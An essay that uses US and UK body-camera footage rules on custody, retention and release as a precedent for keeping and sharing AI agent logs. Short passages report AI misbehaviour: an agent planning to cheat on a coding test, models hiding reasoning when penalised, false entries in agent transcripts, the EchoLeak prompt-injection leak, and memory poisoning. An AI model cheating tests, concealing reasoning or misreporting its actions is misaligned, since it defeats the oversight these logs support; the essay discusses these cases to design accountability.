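# Police body-camera footage rules as a precedent for access to AI agent logs

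## What do body-camera footage and agent logs record?

A body camera is worn on a police officer's uniform and records video and sound of encounters with the public. Police agencies in the United States have spent about a decade working out how long to keep the footage, who may see it and when to publish it. Companies and governments that run AI agents now face much the same questions about their logs. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, email or a code runner. An agent log stores the agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls, results and times. In both cases, an organisation keeps a record of work done by its own officers or software, and the record includes information about other people who had no say in making it.

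### How body cameras spread

A few police agencies had body cameras long before the public asked for them. *Adopting and Implementing Body-Worn Cameras* (Henry, Rojek and colleagues, 2026), a national survey, found programmes that began as early as 2001. By 2013, an estimated 32% of local departments gave cameras to at least some officers, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Local Police Departments, 2013* (2015). Calls for a video record of police encounters spread across the country after a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown in August 2014.

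In May 2015 the U.S. Department of Justice offered grants for police body cameras as part of President Obama's proposal to buy 50,000 cameras for $75 million over three years (*Justice Department Announces $20 Million in Funding to Support Body-Worn Camera Pilot*). Applicants needed a plan and a training policy before they bought anything, and each local agency had to pay for long-term storage of its footage. The department later announced the first awards, which totaled more than $23.2 million for 73 agencies in 32 states.

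By 2016, 47% of general-purpose law enforcement agencies had acquired cameras, and by 2020 about 62% of departments had them. In 2025, 91.6% of the 699 agencies that responded to Henry and colleagues had cameras. Only 28% of the agencies they contacted responded, and those without cameras had less reason to, so the true share may well be lower. Adoption has still clearly risen, with jumps in 2015 and 2016 and again between 2020 and 2022, after a Minneapolis officer killed George Floyd. Agencies in 20 states reported that state law or policy now requires cameras.

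People wanted different things from police body cameras. Attorney General Loretta Lynch spoke of "tremendous promise for enhancing transparency, promoting accountability, and advancing public safety". Reformers hoped that footage would break the "blue wall of silence", the habit among officers of covering for one another, according to *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras*, a history of the technology by the R Street Institute, a think tank. When the Bureau of Justice Statistics (2018) asked police agencies why they had acquired cameras, about 80% gave officer safety as a main reason, and about as many gave better evidence, fewer civilian complaints and lower liability. Accountability was a main reason for 73%. The same footage was supposed to both check officers and protect them, and research on whether it has done either is mixed.

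In the early years of police body cameras, according to the R Street Institute, agencies had no formal policies, officers sometimes forgot to turn the cameras on, and each agency decided which footage the public saw. Critics alleged that departments released the videos that supported their own account and withheld the rest. States began writing rules for the cameras only about a decade ago.

A body-camera file usually holds more than pictures and sound. Among the agencies with cameras that Henry and colleagues surveyed, 85.3% have a buffer that saves video from before the officer starts recording, 58.3% have GPS, and 86.7% require officers to tag each video by type of incident. The file lacks a good view of the officer because the lens points outward, at whoever the officer is dealing with. The officer's reasons for acting have to come from what the officer said at the time or says afterwards.

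### What an agent log holds

An agent log is almost entirely text, and its main subject is the agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what a log should contain for investigators to work out why an agent caused harm. It starts with a record of every input and output of the AI model and of the code around it that formats prompts, filters text and connects the model to its tools.

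In a typical run, the model receives the user's request along with system instructions, which the developer or deployer has written in advance for every user. (The developer builds the model or agent, and the deployer puts it to use, for itself or for customers.) The model then writes a chain of thought, the text it produces while working out what to do. Next it makes a tool call, a structured request to an outside program that gives the tool's name and the details the tool needs. The tool sends back a result, the model reads it, and the cycle repeats until the agent delivers an answer or stops. The log records a time and a set of identifiers for each step. A transcript is the part of the log that shows one run from start to end in readable form.

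How much of this a log contains depends on its settings. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a technical standard still in development, gives software makers common names for the fields. It calls for logs to include the model's name and identifiers for the agent, its version and the conversation whenever they are available. The system instructions and the messages going in and out are opt-in, and the standard warns that the messages are likely to contain personal data. A company can therefore follow the standard and keep a log that shows the time of every step without any of the instructions or messages.

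Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors are choices in training and design, such as a badly written system instruction. Contextual factors are conditions the agent meets in use, such as a web page with malicious text. Cognitive errors are visible lapses in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. They use this term without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind. According to them, user requests and outside information help test for contextual factors, while logs from the surrounding code help test for system factors. Chains of thought, the agent's actions, timestamps and identifiers help test for all three kinds of cause.

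Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but the public notices don't include the information needed to explain why the assistant followed the instructions. It may have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or it may have distinguished them and followed the attacker's anyway. To find out which happened, investigators would want the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the chain of thought and the history of changes to Copilot's defences.

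The chain of thought needs careful handling as evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning clearly showed its plan to cheat on a coding test. They also cite research showing that such reasoning does not always match what produces the model's final action, and that penalising a model for writing about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. Body-camera footage has no counterpart to this, since videos do not come with a running commentary from the officer that may or may not be honest. Logs may also omit some facts. If an agent works through a browser, for example, the log may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session.

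### An invented log

Suppose a clinic (the deployer) uses a scheduling agent from a software company (the developer), and the agent emails one patient's appointment details to another patient. The log below is invented, and a real one would be longer and harder to read.

| Entry | Time | Kind of entry | Content | Whom or what it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | System instructions | Find patients by surname and initial. Send confirmations without staff approval. | Developer, clinic |
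| 2 | 09:14:03 | User request | A receptionist asks the agent to email D. Marsh a confirmation of Thursday's cardiology visit. | Patient, clinic |
| 3 | 09:14:05 | Tool call and result | A search of the patient register finds Dana Marsh (cardiology, Thursday 10:30) and Daniel Marsh (physiotherapy, Monday 15:00), with dates of birth and email addresses. | Both patients |
| 4 | 09:14:08 | Chain of thought | Two records match. The Thursday visit is the right one. Daniel's address is the more recent, so use that. | Both patients, developer |
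| 5 | 09:14:10 | Tool call | The agent signs in to the clinic's mail account with a user name and password and sends Dana's details to Daniel's address. | Both patients, clinic, password |
| 6 | 09:14:12 | Result and final answer | The mail server accepts the message. The agent tells the receptionist that the confirmation has gone to D. Marsh. | Clinic |

The log shows all three kinds of cause. The instructions in entry 1 let the agent identify a patient by surname and initial and send the email unchecked, which is a design fault. The request in entry 2 happened to fit two people. In entry 4, the agent took the visit from one record and the address from the other. Each cause needs a different fix. An investigator with only entry 6 would find none of these causes, because that entry looks like a success. Entry 4 gives the newer address as the reason for the mistake, which may or may not be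 what led to the agent's choice. Either way, entries 3 and 5 prove that the email went to the wrong person.

These entries also reveal the most about Dana and Daniel Marsh. Blacking out every name and address would better protect the patients, but it would also hide the error. The password is easier to deal with. An investigator may need to know that the agent used the clinic's own mail account, and Ezell and colleagues ask developers to record how an agent got into each tool, but nobody needs the password itself for that.

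### Who fills each role

An agent's work usually involves more parties than a police encounter does. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the developer, the deployer, the user and the provider of each tool. Whoever operates the agent can in principle see everything that goes in and out, while a tool provider sees only the requests to its own service. The clinic's mail company would have a trace of entry 5 but no record of what led to it.

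| Role | Body-camera footage | Agent log | In the clinic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one whose conduct is in question | The officer, and the agency that trained and sent the officer | The agent, and the developer, deployer and user behind it | The scheduling agent, the software company and the clinic |
| The people recorded | Suspects, victims, witnesses, bystanders | Users, and anyone whose data the agent reads or sends | Dana and Daniel Marsh, the receptionist |
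| The custodian, who holds the record and controls copies | The police agency, often through a cloud storage company | The deployer, the developer or both; tool providers hold fragments | The software company, the clinic or both |
| The overseer | Supervisors, prosecutors, courts, civilian review boards | The deployer's own staff, regulators, courts, outside assessors (organisations independent of the developer) | The clinic's managers, a health privacy regulator |
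| The public | Residents and journalists who request footage | Customers, researchers, journalists | Other patients, other clinics that use the same agent |

The pair in the top row matches least closely. An officer can lose a job and give their own account of what happened. The scheduling agent can do neither in any ordinary sense, so a complaint about it soon becomes a complaint about the people who built it or chose to use it, and they may well blame one another. In the bottom row, the match depends on who runs the agent. A police department is a public body, and residents have a claim to know what it does in their name. That claim applies fairly well to an agent that a government office runs. It is weaker against a private clinic, though patients elsewhere who depend on the same software have their own interest in knowing what it does.

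### Who wants the record, and who would rather keep it private

Some people want the record to judge conduct. A supervisor handling a complaint, a prosecutor or a court needs one particular video, complete and with the people in it identifiable. According to Chan and colleagues, investigators can use agent logs in the same way after an incident, to trace the harm to its source and tie the agent's behaviour to a particular user's choices.

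Other people want records to learn from, and would mostly prefer many records to one. Of the agencies with cameras in Henry and colleagues' survey, 83.1% use footage at least occasionally to mentor officers and 74.3% to train recruits, although far fewer do so regularly. The Policing Project's *Rethinking Response Part Two* describes a Washington State University laboratory that analysed thousands of hours of footage and found that encounters were more likely to end without violence when officers took time to explain what was happening. Such research is still rare, because agencies record far more than anyone can watch. Axon, the leading American supplier of body cameras, holds over 100 petabytes of data, which the Policing Project estimates is more than 5,000 years of video. Most footage is stored without being reviewed.

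Ezell and colleagues model their approach to agents on aviation, where investigators sort the causes of accidents and near misses into common categories and look for patterns across cases. Public databases of AI incidents cannot yet support this kind of analysis because they draw on news reports and voluntary submissions, which seldom include logs.

The two purposes, learning and accountability, can conflict. A company that expects its logs to be used in a lawsuit has a reason to keep fewer records, and Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability already discourages full reporting. Confidential sharing with a regulator would ease that worry and help people learn from the logs. But Ezell and colleagues concede that there is no adequate way to turn such private findings into public accountability, which is what most people want when they ask for a record after a serious harm.

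The people recorded may not want either group to have the record. Body cameras record inside homes and hospitals and during interviews with victims. The Policing Project observes that someone who calls the police may expect to lose some privacy, but cameras also capture passers-by who never expected to be recorded. The intrusion is harder to notice with agents. Dana Marsh never dealt with the scheduling agent and may not know that it exists. People who do use agents could be exposed even more. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over many of a person's activities, information about the agents may amount to information about the person, which governments or deployers could use for surveillance.

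### Retention, access and release

Rules for body-camera footage or agent logs have to settle three things. The first is retention, which covers how long the custodian must keep a record before it may or must delete it, and what places a hold on the record. A hold is an order or rule that stops deletion because of a complaint, an incident or a lawsuit. A record deleted too early can't be recovered. If the software company deletes the log of the run after a week and Dana Marsh hears about the email after a month, there is no log left to examine.

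Access concerns which named people may see the record and how much of it. Dana has a strong claim to know what the agent sent and to whom, but the entries that show this also contain Daniel's date of birth and physiotherapy appointment.

Release makes the record public, either whole or redacted (with parts removed or hidden). One misdirected email would hardly justify release, but a thousand caused by the same fault in clinics across the country might. Someone would then have to decide whether this is a critical incident, an event serious enough to trigger special rules, and whether the company that made the software should have a say in that decision.

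## Who holds the record, and who could alter it?

### From the camera to the archive

Police officers usually start a body-camera recording by pressing a button. Harlan Yu, director of the research group Upturn, described how Axon's cameras do this in a July 2019 article for The Champion, a magazine for defence lawyers. Officers switch the camera on at the start of a shift, and it films without saving anything permanently. When an officer presses the record button, the camera starts saving footage and keeps the 30 seconds before the press, usually without sound. Departments can extend this buffer to two minutes. Pressing the button again ends the recording.

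The video then goes to Evidence.com, Axon's storage system, which keeps permanent records called audit trails. Each video has a trail listing everyone who uploaded it, viewed it or cut a clip from it, and when. Each user and each camera also has a trail. If a camera's trail shows that an officer pressed the button at 2:05 p.m. and again at 2:11, but the defence has received no video of those six minutes, its lawyers know to ask where the video went. They could not have learned of the gap from the videos they did receive.

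The police department decides what happens to the footage, and a company, Axon, keeps track of what the department does with it. This should deter an officer who wants to get rid of a video. It probably does less to restrain the department as a whole, since it is Axon's customer.

### California's custody rules

California Penal Code section 832.18 also covers how footage moves from camera to archive. The legislature added it through AB 69 of the 2015–2016 session (LegiScan's *Bill Text*) and amended it in September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 691* (2026) reproduces the current text.

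Under the section's best practices, an agency decides who downloads the video and when. If the system can't download automatically, the officer's supervisor should take the camera and download the video after a shooting, another use of force or a similarly serious incident. Otherwise an officer who has just shot someone could be carrying the only copy of the evidence. The agency also labels each video by type of event, takes specific measures to prevent tampering, deletion and copying, and states where it stores the data.

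Agencies that use an outside vendor should choose a reputable one, sign a contract that protects the data, and use a system with automatic backups and a built-in audit trail. They should also ask their lawyers whether the storage preserves the chain of custody, the documented history of who has held a piece of evidence. An agency may erase routine footage after 60 days, but it should permanently keep the records of who accessed or deleted footage.

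The police agency owns all footage. Its staff may not view footage for personal use or upload it to social media, and the agency's policy should include sanctions for those who do. These rules restrain individual officers, but the agency still owns the evidence when a complaint is about its own training or orders.

The section also requires an agency only to "consider" these practices when it writes its policy, and it contains no penalty for an agency that considers them and does something else. The 2026 amendment is firmer, though it left the custody rules unchanged from CounselStack's copy of the older text. By 1 July 2027, every agency with a body-camera policy must give emergency medical and other emergency service personnel a way to request redaction of footage of their patients before any public release. The agency must also keep an unredacted copy, so the edited video never replaces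 the original. This is a sensible rule for any record that several people will see in different versions.

### When officers choose what to record

Storage rules can't protect footage that an officer never recorded. *Policing Body Cameras* (Schumm, 2017), a report for a task force of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, collected figures from the cameras' early years. In Albuquerque, Denver and other cities, officers followed the recording rules as little as 30% of the time. In New Orleans, an independent monitor reviewed 145 use-of-force reports and found documented footage for only 49. Allowing officers to switch off cameras at their discretion reduced recording by as much as 42%. These figures are old and come from a handful of cities, so they can't be used to estimate how often officers fail to record today, but they show that officers can often fail to record even when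 a written rule requires it.

Some failures to record are innocent. A former police chief told the task force that officers in a shooting are "in life preservation mode" and may not think of the camera. That is a good reason to take the decision away from them, because an innocent failure can lose the evidence as completely as a dishonest one, and the two are hard to tell apart afterwards.

The buffer, which saves footage from just before an officer presses record, catches some of what officers leave out. In 2017, a Baltimore officer dropped a soup can in an empty lot, then pressed the button and "discovered" a bag of drugs inside it. The camera had saved the previous half-minute. Public defenders exposed the officer, who was convicted of fabricating evidence, and prosecutors dropped dozens of cases that relied on this officer and two other officers. Yu points out in The Champion that an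 officer who understood the buffer could have waited longer before pressing the button.

The task force wanted cameras to run throughout every public encounter, with strict limits on who could watch the footage. Constant recording picks up informants, victims and children, and may make people less willing to talk to the police. The task force accepted this privacy objection only for private homes, where the officer should ask for consent and the resident should decide. Defence lawyers supported this much recording even though footage often helps to convict their clients. Two public defenders said their clients almost always prefer a video to the officer's word alone.

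Whoever configures an AI agent's log decides in advance what it records, and customers may never learn of that choice. But an auditor can check one setting far more easily than thousands of decisions by police officers about when to record.

### Watching the video before writing the report

An officer may be able to watch the footage before giving an account of what happened. In 2017 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Upturn scored the body-camera policies of major police departments. More than 75% of the departments let officers review their footage whenever they wished, even after using force. About 15% required officers to make an initial report before watching footage of certain serious uses of force, but let them watch it at any time in less severe cases.

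The argument for letting officers watch the footage before they write their reports is that the reports will be more accurate. Human memory is poor, especially of sudden and frightening events, and a report that gets the order of events wrong can mislead a prosecutor or harm a suspect. Some police chiefs also feel that withholding the video sets a trap for officers, because any honest mistake will later look like a lie.

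However, video changes what people remember and can even create false memories. Once an officer watches the video, the officer's recollection is no longer separate evidence, and the report may match the footage because the officer took the details from it. A jury that doesn't know this may find the officer more reliable than a suspect or witness who had to rely on memory. An expert quoted by Schumm also points out that people can watch the video to learn what happened, but need the officer's memory from before the viewing to learn what the officer perceived, so neither purpose requires the officer to watch first.

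The Police Executive Research Forum, an organisation that studies police practice, originally favoured letting officers watch and later changed its position because of the research on memory. The defence lawyers' task force proposed that officers write a first report, then watch the video under supervision and add whatever they had missed or got wrong. This seems right to me as a matter of evidence, if one may put it so baldly:

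 the corrections still reach the file, and the first account survives beside them. It also largely answers the chiefs' worry about traps, provided that departments treat ordinary discrepancies as ordinary.

A police report can match unaltered body-camera video and still mislead. In Marion County, Florida, in 2014, body cameras recorded shaky footage of a struggle and deputies shouting "Stop resisting!", and a deputy wrote that the suspect would not comply. A surveillance camera on a nearby building showed the man surrendering while five deputies punched and kneed him. Four of them later pleaded guilty to federal civil rights charges. The police did not control the building's camera, and without its video the two police records would have seemed to confirm each other.

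An agent has hardly any memory to protect in this way. If someone asks the model about the misdirected email after the run is over, it usually has only the transcript to go on, so its explanation adds no separate evidence. But if the clinic's receptionist and the software company's engineers write down what they remember before they study the log, investigators will have something to compare it with.

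### Agent logs in several hands

A police department normally has the whole recording from an officer's camera, but an agent's record may be split among the developer, the deployer, the user and the services the agent calls. Suppose the software company in the clinic case rents its AI model from another company. The record might then be divided as follows.

| Party | What it probably holds | What it probably lacks |
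|---|---|---|
| Software company (developer) | Instructions, tool calls and results, if it chose to save them | What happened to the email after delivery |
| Model company | Text going into and out of the model | How the surrounding code carried out the tool calls |
| Clinic (deployer) | The patient register and its access records | The chain of thought |
| Receptionist (user) | The request and the final answer | Everything in between |
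| Mail company (a service the agent calls) | Sender, recipient, time and message | Why the agent chose that address |

A vendor's records of a commercial coding agent can also be incomplete. Anthropic's Compliance API now lets a company's own software retrieve transcripts of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026), the API doesn't capture local configurations, hooks (commands that users set to run automatically on their own machines), or the activity of other companies' models. An employer with every transcript from Anthropic could still be unable to explain what happened on an employee's computer.

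Custody of the logs is more divided when agents deal with one another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems by how much governance their agents share. One organisation may govern every agent, several may work under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no authority over them all. In the last two cases, failures can arise from exchanges that no single organisation's controls cover. If the clinic's agent arranged appointments with a hospital's agent, for example, each side would have its own agent's reasoning but only the messages from the other. Organisations would have to agree before an incident, while nobody knows who will be blamed, to keep their logs and share them afterwards.

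When different parties hold parts of the record, an event takes longer to reconstruct, but the record is also harder to falsify. If the software company changed its log to show the email going to Dana Marsh, the mail company's record would still show Daniel's address. Like the owner of the building in Marion County, the mail company would have its own record and little reason to take sides.

### Sealing a log against later changes

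Two common ways to protect a log from later changes are append-only storage and chained hashes. Append-only storage accepts new entries but prevents old ones from being altered or deleted, either permanently or for a set period. In a strict version, even an administrator can't change them, but the owner of the machines could still replace the whole store with an edited copy. Chained hashes allow an outsider to detect such a replacement.

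A hash is a short string of characters that a mathematical function computes from data. The same data always give the same hash, and even a small change gives a very different one. With a good function, nobody can in practice find other data that produce the same hash. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from that entry and the previous hash. If *H* is the function, *e* an entry and *h* its hash, then *h*₁ = *H*(*e*₁), *h*₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *e*₂) and *h*₃ = *H*(*h*₂, *e*₃).

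Here is a shortened version of the clinic's log. The four-character hashes are invented; SHA-256, a widely used function, gives 64 characters.

| Entry | Content | What goes into the hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent searches for D. Marsh and finds two patients. | Entry 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | The agent sends Dana's details to Daniel's address. | 7c1e and entry 2 | b940 |
| 3 | The mail server accepts the message. | b940 and entry 3 | 2fd8 |

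Suppose the software company later rewrites entry 2 so that the email seems to have gone to Dana. The hash of entry 2 then changes from b940 to e35a. The company can put e35a in the log, but the hash of entry 3 depends on the hash of entry 2, so it changes too, from 2fd8 to 91c7. If the clinic wrote down 2fd8 when the run ended, it can recompute the chain and see that something has changed. It needs only that last hash to check all three entries.

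If nobody outside the company has 2fd8, the company can edit entry 2, recompute every hash after it and present a chain with no visible break. It could also drop entry 3 and pass off the first two as the complete log. The company therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to someone it does not control, such as the clinic or an auditor.

A match then proves that nobody has changed, removed or reordered the entries since the outsider received the hash, but it doesn't prove that entry 1 was true. If the software wrote that the search had found one patient when it had found two, the chain would preserve the false statement. The log could also be incomplete, because an action that the software never recorded leaves no gap in the chain. To find such errors, investigators need another record, such as the mail company's record or the clinic's register of searches.

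Chained hashes are compatible with rules that require deleting old data. If the software builds the chain from a hash of each entry rather than its text, the custodian can later delete the text and keep the hash. The software should mix a random value into each hash and delete that value along with the text. Otherwise someone could recover a short entry, such as a date of birth, by hashing every possible value until one matched.

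### Keeping control away from the party recorded

The more serious weakness is that an entry can be false when it is first written. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found false entries in about 7% of the agent transcripts they evaluated.

Police experience suggests that the party recorded must not control the record, and the same rule suits agent logs. An officer should not have the final say over what the record includes, whether it is changed or deleted, or who sees it. An agent should not be able to write to its own log. Separate software, which the agent cannot reach, should record what the agent sends and what comes back. The rule also has to apply to the organisation behind the officer or agent. Even if the scheduling agent cannot alter its log, the software company still could, and it would have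 the most to lose from the careless instructions it wrote.

The defence lawyers' task force took the rule furthest by proposing that an independent civilian board hold all body-camera footage, because the organisations being held to account could otherwise prevent a video from existing or keep it from view. The mayor, the police, the city council, the defence bar and community groups might each choose one of the board's five members. Its staff would handle requests and redaction, and prosecution and defence would get access at the same time. Schumm argues that independent custody would also spare courts many disputes about tampering. California, by contrast, makes footage the agency's property.

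Giving a board a full copy of every agent log would be hard to justify. The volume would be enormous, most runs would never matter to anyone, and the board would learn a great deal about people like Dana and Daniel Marsh, who have given it no reason to look at them. It is usually better to let the company store the logs and give outsiders enough power to detect and prevent interference. After a serious incident, an independent custodian could take a complete copy, much as a California supervisor takes an officer's camera after a shooting.

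### When someone steals the record

Each additional copy of a log is another place it can be stolen from. In October 2026 Warp, a company whose software lets programmers direct coding agents, disclosed that attackers had exploited one of its vendors and exposed agent logs and usage data. The chief executive estimated that the breach may have affected roughly 1% of users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Warp Breach Exposes AI Agent Logs, Telemetry* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site BleepingComputer. Warp's website lists at least 800,000 users, so 1% would be about 8,000 people or more. The company did not clarify whether the logs contained source code, prompts or passwords, so it is difficult for those users to judge the harm.

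The coding company Cursor gave a much fuller account of a theft from its own storage in *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November 2026. Cursor reported that it had shared stored agent traces with a vendor, Fireworks, and had given the vendor an access key. An attacker obtained the key and copied the traces, most of them from 2025. The traces came from sessions outside Cursor's Privacy Mode, so the company was allowed to use them to train models. The theft exposed the traces of fewer than 0.05% of users.

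A few of those traces contained credentials, such as access keys, that nobody had removed. Starting with these, the attacker got into other services that Cursor used and reached archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials. On 29 October the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to plant malicious copies of Anthropic's popular Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. The copies stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one. The attacker was thus able to use old logs, which Cursor kept for analysis, to attack people who did not appear in them.

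Attackers took billing information, datasets, and secrets that give access to other systems in two breaches of Fireworks in October, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Notion, which makes software for shared documents, was another Fireworks customer. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion workspaces, and that most of the transcripts were unattributable. That may protect the people in the transcripts, but it makes it hard to warn them.

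The storage that Cursor shared with Fireworks was read-only, so the key let the attacker copy the traces but not alter them. A chain of hashes would not have detected the theft, because it reveals only changes to the records. The best defence against theft is to keep dangerous material out of the log. If the clinic's log still contained the password, anyone who stole the log could read the clinic's mail.

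An outside auditor can check the log without holding a copy of it. The software company could send the auditor only the last hash of each day's log. The auditor could then tell whether the company had changed an entry, and someone who broke into the auditor's system would find nothing about Dana or Daniel Marsh. But if the company deleted the whole log, the auditor could not recover it.

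## How long must the record be kept?

A custodian can lawfully delete a record on schedule, even if someone might need it later. To guard against this, body-camera rules in many American states sort footage into two tiers. Agencies keep routine video, such as a traffic stop that ends in a warning, for a short default period. They keep video for years if it involves an arrest, a use of force, a complaint or a request. Agencies can then discard most of what they record and still have the videos that people are likely to argue about, provided someone marks those videos before the default period ends.

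### The two tiers in Illinois and New Jersey

The Illinois General Assembly's *50 ILCS 706/10-20* requires the police agency or its vendor to keep every recording for 90 days. If anyone alters or erases a recording in that time, the agency must make a written record of who did it and why, and keep that record for a year. After 90 days the agency must destroy the recording unless the encounter counts as flagged or a supervisor wants the video for training.

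The law treats an encounter as flagged if the officer fired a gun or used force, if anyone died or suffered great bodily harm, or if it led to a detention or arrest for more than a minor traffic offence. A complaint, even an informal one, or a misconduct investigation also flags the encounter. A supervisor, prosecutor, defendant or court can flag a video as evidence in a criminal case, and the recording officer can flag it for official purposes. The agency must keep a flagged video for at least two years from the date of the flag. If the video has been used in a legal proceeding, the agency cannot destroy it until a court issues a final order.

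Suppose an Illinois officer stops a driver on 1 March and lets the driver go. The 90 days end on 30 May. If the driver complains on 20 May, the agency must keep the video for at least two more years. If the driver waits until 10 June to complain, the agency should already have destroyed it.

New Jersey allows more time. Its current law, reprinted in the NJ State Law Library's *Legislative History Checklist* (2022), requires agencies to keep footage for at least 180 days and then delete it permanently. A complaint from someone in the video extends the period to at least three years. The people filmed, the parents of a filmed child and the next of kin of a filmed person who has died can also get three years by asking, without alleging wrongdoing. An officer who asks must have a reasonable case that the video is useful evidence. Passers-by who appear only incidentally have no right to ask.

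New Jersey's other retention periods depend on what the footage might be needed for. If the video shows a use of force, or an arrest with no continuing prosecution, the agency keeps it until the deadline for suing the police has passed. If the incident is under internal investigation, the agency keeps the footage until that case is over. These rules are more sensible than a round number of years, because the agency keeps the video for as long as it could help settle a dispute.

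### From 14 days to 180

South Carolina became the first state to require body cameras in 2015, according to the Municipal Association of South Carolina. The statute left the details to the South Carolina Law Enforcement Training Council, whose guidelines set a minimum of 14 days for video that involves no investigation or arrest. Nevada's statute itself sets a 15-day minimum. New Mexico's *SB 368*, a 2023 act, sets a minimum of 120 days. California's code, as reproduced by FindLaw, recommends 60 days for routine footage and two years for marked footage.

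British forces mostly set their own default retention periods. The Metropolitan Police in London automatically deletes footage within 31 days unless it needs it for legal proceedings. The Civil Nuclear Constabulary, the armed force that guards nuclear sites, gives the same 31-day period in *Body Worn Video*, but Essex Police keeps footage for at least 60 days.

| Place | Routine footage | Must the agency delete it afterwards? | Marked footage |
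|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | At least 14 days | No | As laws on evidence and expungement require |
| Nevada | At least 15 days | No | No separate period in the body-camera section |
| Metropolitan Police | Up to 31 days | Yes, automatically | While the force needs it, with regular reviews |
| California (recommended) | At least 60 days | No | At least 2 years; longer for criminal evidence |
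| Illinois | 90 days | Yes | At least 2 years from the flag |
| New Mexico | At least 120 days | No | No separate period in the body-camera section |
| New Jersey | At least 180 days | Yes | At least 3 years, or until a case or deadline ends |

Only a rule that requires deletion protects the people in the video, so the third column of the table matters as much as the second. A Nevada agency could keep every routine video for ten years without violating the state's 15-day minimum, while an Illinois agency would break the law by keeping it past day 90.

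Agencies often keep footage longer than the legal minimum. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Retention and Release*, a chart of city policies from about 2015, lists 45 days for Las Vegas, three times Nevada's minimum. Retention periods in the chart ranged from 45 days to two years, and several cities didn't specify one.

### Why keep less, and why keep more

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) campaigns both for police accountability and against surveillance, and it had to weigh these two aims in *A Model Act for Regulating the Use of Wearable Body Cameras* (2015), a draft law for states to copy. The act would keep routine video for six months. It would keep video for three years if it involved force, a felony arrest or a complaint, or if an officer or a person filmed requested it. New Jersey's law looks much like the model act.

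Chad Marlow of the ACLU argued for deleting footage because "99.9 percent of it is going to be absolutely useless", according to the news site InsideSources. If almost none of it will ever help anyone, a large archive mostly holds footage of strangers at bad moments. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's chart also lists the high cost of storing video and the risk that a large collection becomes a surveillance tool when agencies share it.

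Some complaints arrive late, however. In October 2020 New Jersey's governor, Philip Murphy, sent *Assembly Bill No. 4312* (2020) back to the legislature with changes. He supported a longer default retention period because the state's existing 90 days could run out before anyone knew that the footage mattered. He gave the example of a person whose health prevented them from complaining in time, and someone injured by police may well spend those weeks in hospital.

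Defendants can have the same problem. Suppose an officer stops a man for a broken headlight and lets him go, and four months later the police charge him with a burglary committed across town at the time of the stop. The video is his alibi, but nobody had a reason to mark it when it was recorded, so it would be kept only for the default period. In New Jersey he would still have about two months to ask for it, but in Illinois the agency would have had to destroy it a month earlier.

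More than 200 New Jersey agencies already used cameras, and Murphy warned that an immediate switch to the longer default would force some to renegotiate storage contracts. The final law therefore applied the 180-day period only to new contracts.

A retention period also needs more than a small fine to enforce it, since a custodian with something to hide may prefer the fine to a damaging video. If New Jersey police fail to keep footage as the law requires, and a defendant reasonably claims that it would have helped the defence, the court presumes that it would have. The prosecution can try to rebut this. People suing the police for misconduct get a similar presumption. In New Mexico, a court may presume that an officer who breaks the agency's camera policy acted in bad faith, and may hold the officer liable for the loss of evidence. New Jersey's approach seems the better model for companies,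 because it removes the advantage of losing the record.

Text takes up far less room than video, so storage cost is a weaker reason for short retention periods with agent logs, and the risk of theft is a stronger one. Most of the agent traces that the attacker stole from Cursor in 2026 dated from 2025, and a rule requiring deletion after six months would have removed most of them before the theft.

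### The European Union's six months

The EU AI Act comes closest to a general retention law for agent logs, but it covers only AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers, roughly the developers, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers, so if a provider and a deployer each hold part of a log, each must keep its own part.

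None of these duties applies yet. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as lifts. The separate duty to report serious incidents, in Article 73, has applied since 2 August 2026. A provider may therefore have to report an incident in early 2027, before the Act requires it to keep the log that would explain what happened.

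Six months is a long default by the standards of body-camera law, and about the same as New Jersey's. But the three articles don't require incident logs to be kept longer than routine ones, and they set no deadline for deleting routine logs. That limit has to come from the general rule in EU data protection law that organisations should not keep personal data for longer than they need it.

Pustozerova and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts on security incidents involving agents, doubt that six months is always enough. Some agents store notes in memory and read them in later sessions. An attacker can plant malicious instructions there in small, harmless-looking pieces, and months may pass before anyone notices. By then, the log entries that show the first piece may be gone. Even a surviving log may lack the necessary details, since the Act doesn't specify that logs must include tool calls,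 changes to memory or tasks passed between agents. The researchers suggest that companies may want to protect themselves by logging more than the law requires.

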